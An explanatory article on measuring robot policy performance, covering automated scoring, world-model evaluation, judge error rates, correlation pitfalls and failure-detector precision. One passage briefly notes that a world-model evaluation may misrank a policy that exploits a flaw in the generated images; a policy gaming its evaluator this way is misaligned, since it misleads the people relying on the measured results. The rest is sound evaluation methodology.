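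Human evaluation of robots is slow. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing one policy, OpenVLA, against its alternatives took more than 2,500 attempts and 100 hours of human work. The paper's system automates scoring and resetting the scene. For each new task, a person collects about 1,000 images of success and failure, which takes less than ten minutes, and about 100 demonstrations of putting the objects back. The developers then fine-tune a robot policy to reset the scene and a vision-language model to judge success from the final image.

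Across six policies and five tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task, AutoEval's success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run tests. In a 24-hour run of about 850 attempts, people had to intervene only three times. A physics simulator was less dependable and gave one policy a very low score on a task that the policy usually completed in reality.

Judging success is easier for AutoEval than for a general reward model because AutoEval evaluates one task from one fixed camera under constant lighting. A detailed check of 50 attempts still found three false successes, which the researchers trace to failed resets. For example, if an aubergine stays in the sink after one attempt, the next attempt begins with the task already complete.

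The robot's condition can also change during a test. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the motors overheated after about eight hours of continuous work, and the measured success rate of an unchanged policy fell. Even a perfect judge would have measured that decline, so a policy tested late in the day would have looked worse than an equally good one tested in the morning. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

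Measured success also depends on how success is defined. AutoEval checks the state at the end of an attempt, while the *SOLE-R1* tests count an attempt as successful if the robot meets the condition at any moment. A robot that puts a cup on a tray and then knocks it off would fail under AutoEval's definition but pass under the one in *SOLE-R1*.

### Evaluation inside a world model

The kind of world model used for planning can also replace the robot when testing a policy. The policy receives a real starting image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the process repeats. A vision-language model then judges the generated video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that this method preserved the ranking of policies. The world model reproduced arm movements well but had trouble with objects.

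World models' errors in predicting how objects behave tend to inflate estimated success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) describes world models that show a successful lift after the gripper has missed the object. Its developers added failed attempts to the training data to reduce such errors. They report a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and real success rates across three policies and four tasks.

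*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested surgical robot policies in videos generated by a world model, and its results help separate the world model's errors from the judge's. Success rates were on average 14.0 percentage points higher than on the real robot when people judged the videos, and 15.3 points higher when a learned classifier did. Nearly all of the inflation therefore came from the videos rather than the classifier.

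Judges can also err in the other direction, by rejecting successes. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents another world model, used GPT-5 as the judge and checked it on 100 real clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 accepted 66 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures. At those rates, policies with true success rates of 20, 50 and 80 percent would be measured as 21, 38 and 55 percent. The check used real clips, so GPT-5's error rates on generated video may be different.

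Those three readings lie on a straight line when plotted against the true rates, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the last reading is 25 points too low. A high correlation shows that a method ranks policies correctly and spaces them consistently, but not that its reported success rates are right.

The correlation is also imprecise when there are few policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 starting situations. With only six policies, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The test also gave the world model each policy's whole action sequence in advance, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement depends on which policies are tested. A world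 model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

Some evaluators try to reduce the judge's errors by asking it several times. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a vision-language model judges each video five times and the majority verdict is used. If each verdict were independently right 80 percent of the time, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But the five verdicts share many errors because they come from the same model and video, so the real gain is probably smaller. *World-Gymnast* also tested its policy, which was trained inside a world model, on real robots through AutoEval.

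A few real trials can correct the results of many simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this with prediction-powered inference, using the simulator's outcome in place of the judge's verdict. They repeat each real trial in a matching simulation, then add the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes to the average result of many further simulations. With a physics simulator, this reduced the number of real trials needed for similarly tight bounds by 20 to 25 percent. The reduction was modest because the simulator only partly predicted individual outcomes, and there is no reduction if the gap between simulation and reality is large enough.

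### Detecting a failure during an attempt

A failure detector watches one attempt and raises an alarm. Its recall is the share of failures that it flags, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 100 attempts by a robot arm at seven tasks, in scenes new to the model. Seventy attempts failed, half through irreversible accidents such as spills and half through lack of progress. Their method calculates the correlation between estimated progress and time over a sliding window, usually of five estimates, and flags a failure when the correlation drops below −0.5.

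Suppose a robot drops an object and its progress estimates run 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first five estimates have a correlation with time of −0.25, which doesn't trigger the alarm, but the last five have a correlation of −0.82, which does. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the decline, so even a steady fall from 0.500 to 0.496 gives −1. If the robot stalls and the estimates are only random noise, about one window in five falls below −0.5. A stall will therefore trigger the alarm eventually, but a necessary pause may trigger it too.

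Robometer's mean F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.48 for a baseline that measures the robot policy's uncertainty about its next action tokens. The last figure can't be an F1 score for detecting failures, because the baseline flagged none of them, which makes its recall and its F1 score zero. The published scores for this baseline and for VLAC fit the detection of successes instead. Recalculating F1 from the average rates, with 70 percent failures, gives a different picture:

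| Detector | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Published F1 | F1 for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 77% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward | 69% | 37% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| VLAC | 95% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Token uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Flagging every attempt | 100% | 100% | – | 0.82 |

Flagging every attempt would have given a slightly higher F1 than Robometer's, so F1 is a poor measure when most attempts fail. The difference between the first two columns is more informative because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. It is 47 points for Robometer, 32 for RoboReward, 20 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for VLAC. Robometer still comes first, but the false alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 30 successful attempts. Its results also varied by task. When the robot folded a towel, it caught 54 percent of failures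 and flagged 44 percent of successes.

### When failures are rare

A robot in regular use should fail much less often than 70 percent of the time. If a share $b$ of attempts fail, and a detector has recall $R$ and flags a share $a$ of successful attempts, its precision is

$$\frac{b\,R}{b\,R + (1 - b)\,a}.$$

A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 95 percent when 70 percent of attempts fail, but 30 percent when 5 percent fail, because there are many more successes for it to flag by mistake. At a 5 percent failure rate, 1,000 attempts would include 50 failures. A detector with Robometer's average recall and false alarm rate would catch about 38 of them and raise 285 false alarms, for a precision of 12 percent. Reaching 80 percent precision at this failure rate with a recall of 0.8 would require a false alarm rate of about 1 percent.

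The absence of alarms is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and reported no faults in one batch of conversations. If a detector catches 20 percent of failures and raises no alarm in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Calculating that limit requires knowing the detector's recall, which has to come from human labels.

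### Setting the threshold and asking for help

Low precision can be acceptable if failures are very harmful. Suppose letting a failure continue is ten times as harmful as stopping a good attempt. If an attempt has failure probability $P$, the expected harm is $10P$ from continuing and $1 - P$ from stopping, so the robot should stop when $P$ exceeds about 9 percent. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities. If attempts that the detector rates 9 percent likely to fail actually fail 30 percent of the time, the robot will continue many attempts that it should have stopped.

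Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming that the scores are probabilities. The developer might record the highest failure score in each of 200 successful attempts and set the threshold so that 15 percent of those scores exceed it. A new successful attempt then has about a 15 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, however often the detector checks it. The guarantee holds only for attempts like those in the sample, so the developer needs to set a new threshold after changing the policy or camera. *FIERCE* (2026), which trains a combined progress and failure model, averages some of its results over conformal levels of 15, 20 and 25 percent. If these are false alarm rates, as is usual, even a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of at most 26 percent when 5 percent of attempts fail.

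An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. Robometer flags drops and spills shortly after they happen, which can stop the robot from making things worse but can't prevent the drop or spill itself. A stall leaves more time to help. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues note that a longer stretch of video provides better evidence but is less useful while the robot is working. *FIERCE* therefore also tests its detector on only the first half of each attempt. This is a stricter test than judging complete videos, although the halfway point is unknown while an attempt is still under way.

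In uncertain cases, a detector can abstain and ask a person. In the example above, suppose asking is half as bad as a needless stop and the person always judges correctly. Asking is then the best choice when the probability of failure is between 5 and 50 percent. The robot should continue below that range and stop above it.

Letting the judge abstain also helps with measurement, provided the developer doesn't drop the unscored attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 100 attempts, rejects 20 and abstains on 20. Dropping the 20 unscored attempts gives a success rate of 75 percent. If a person reviews them and finds only 5 successes, the rate across all 100 attempts is 65 percent. *Physical AI* recommends reporting how many attempts the automatic judge scored and how many errors remained after human review, along with both error rates for each type of failure.
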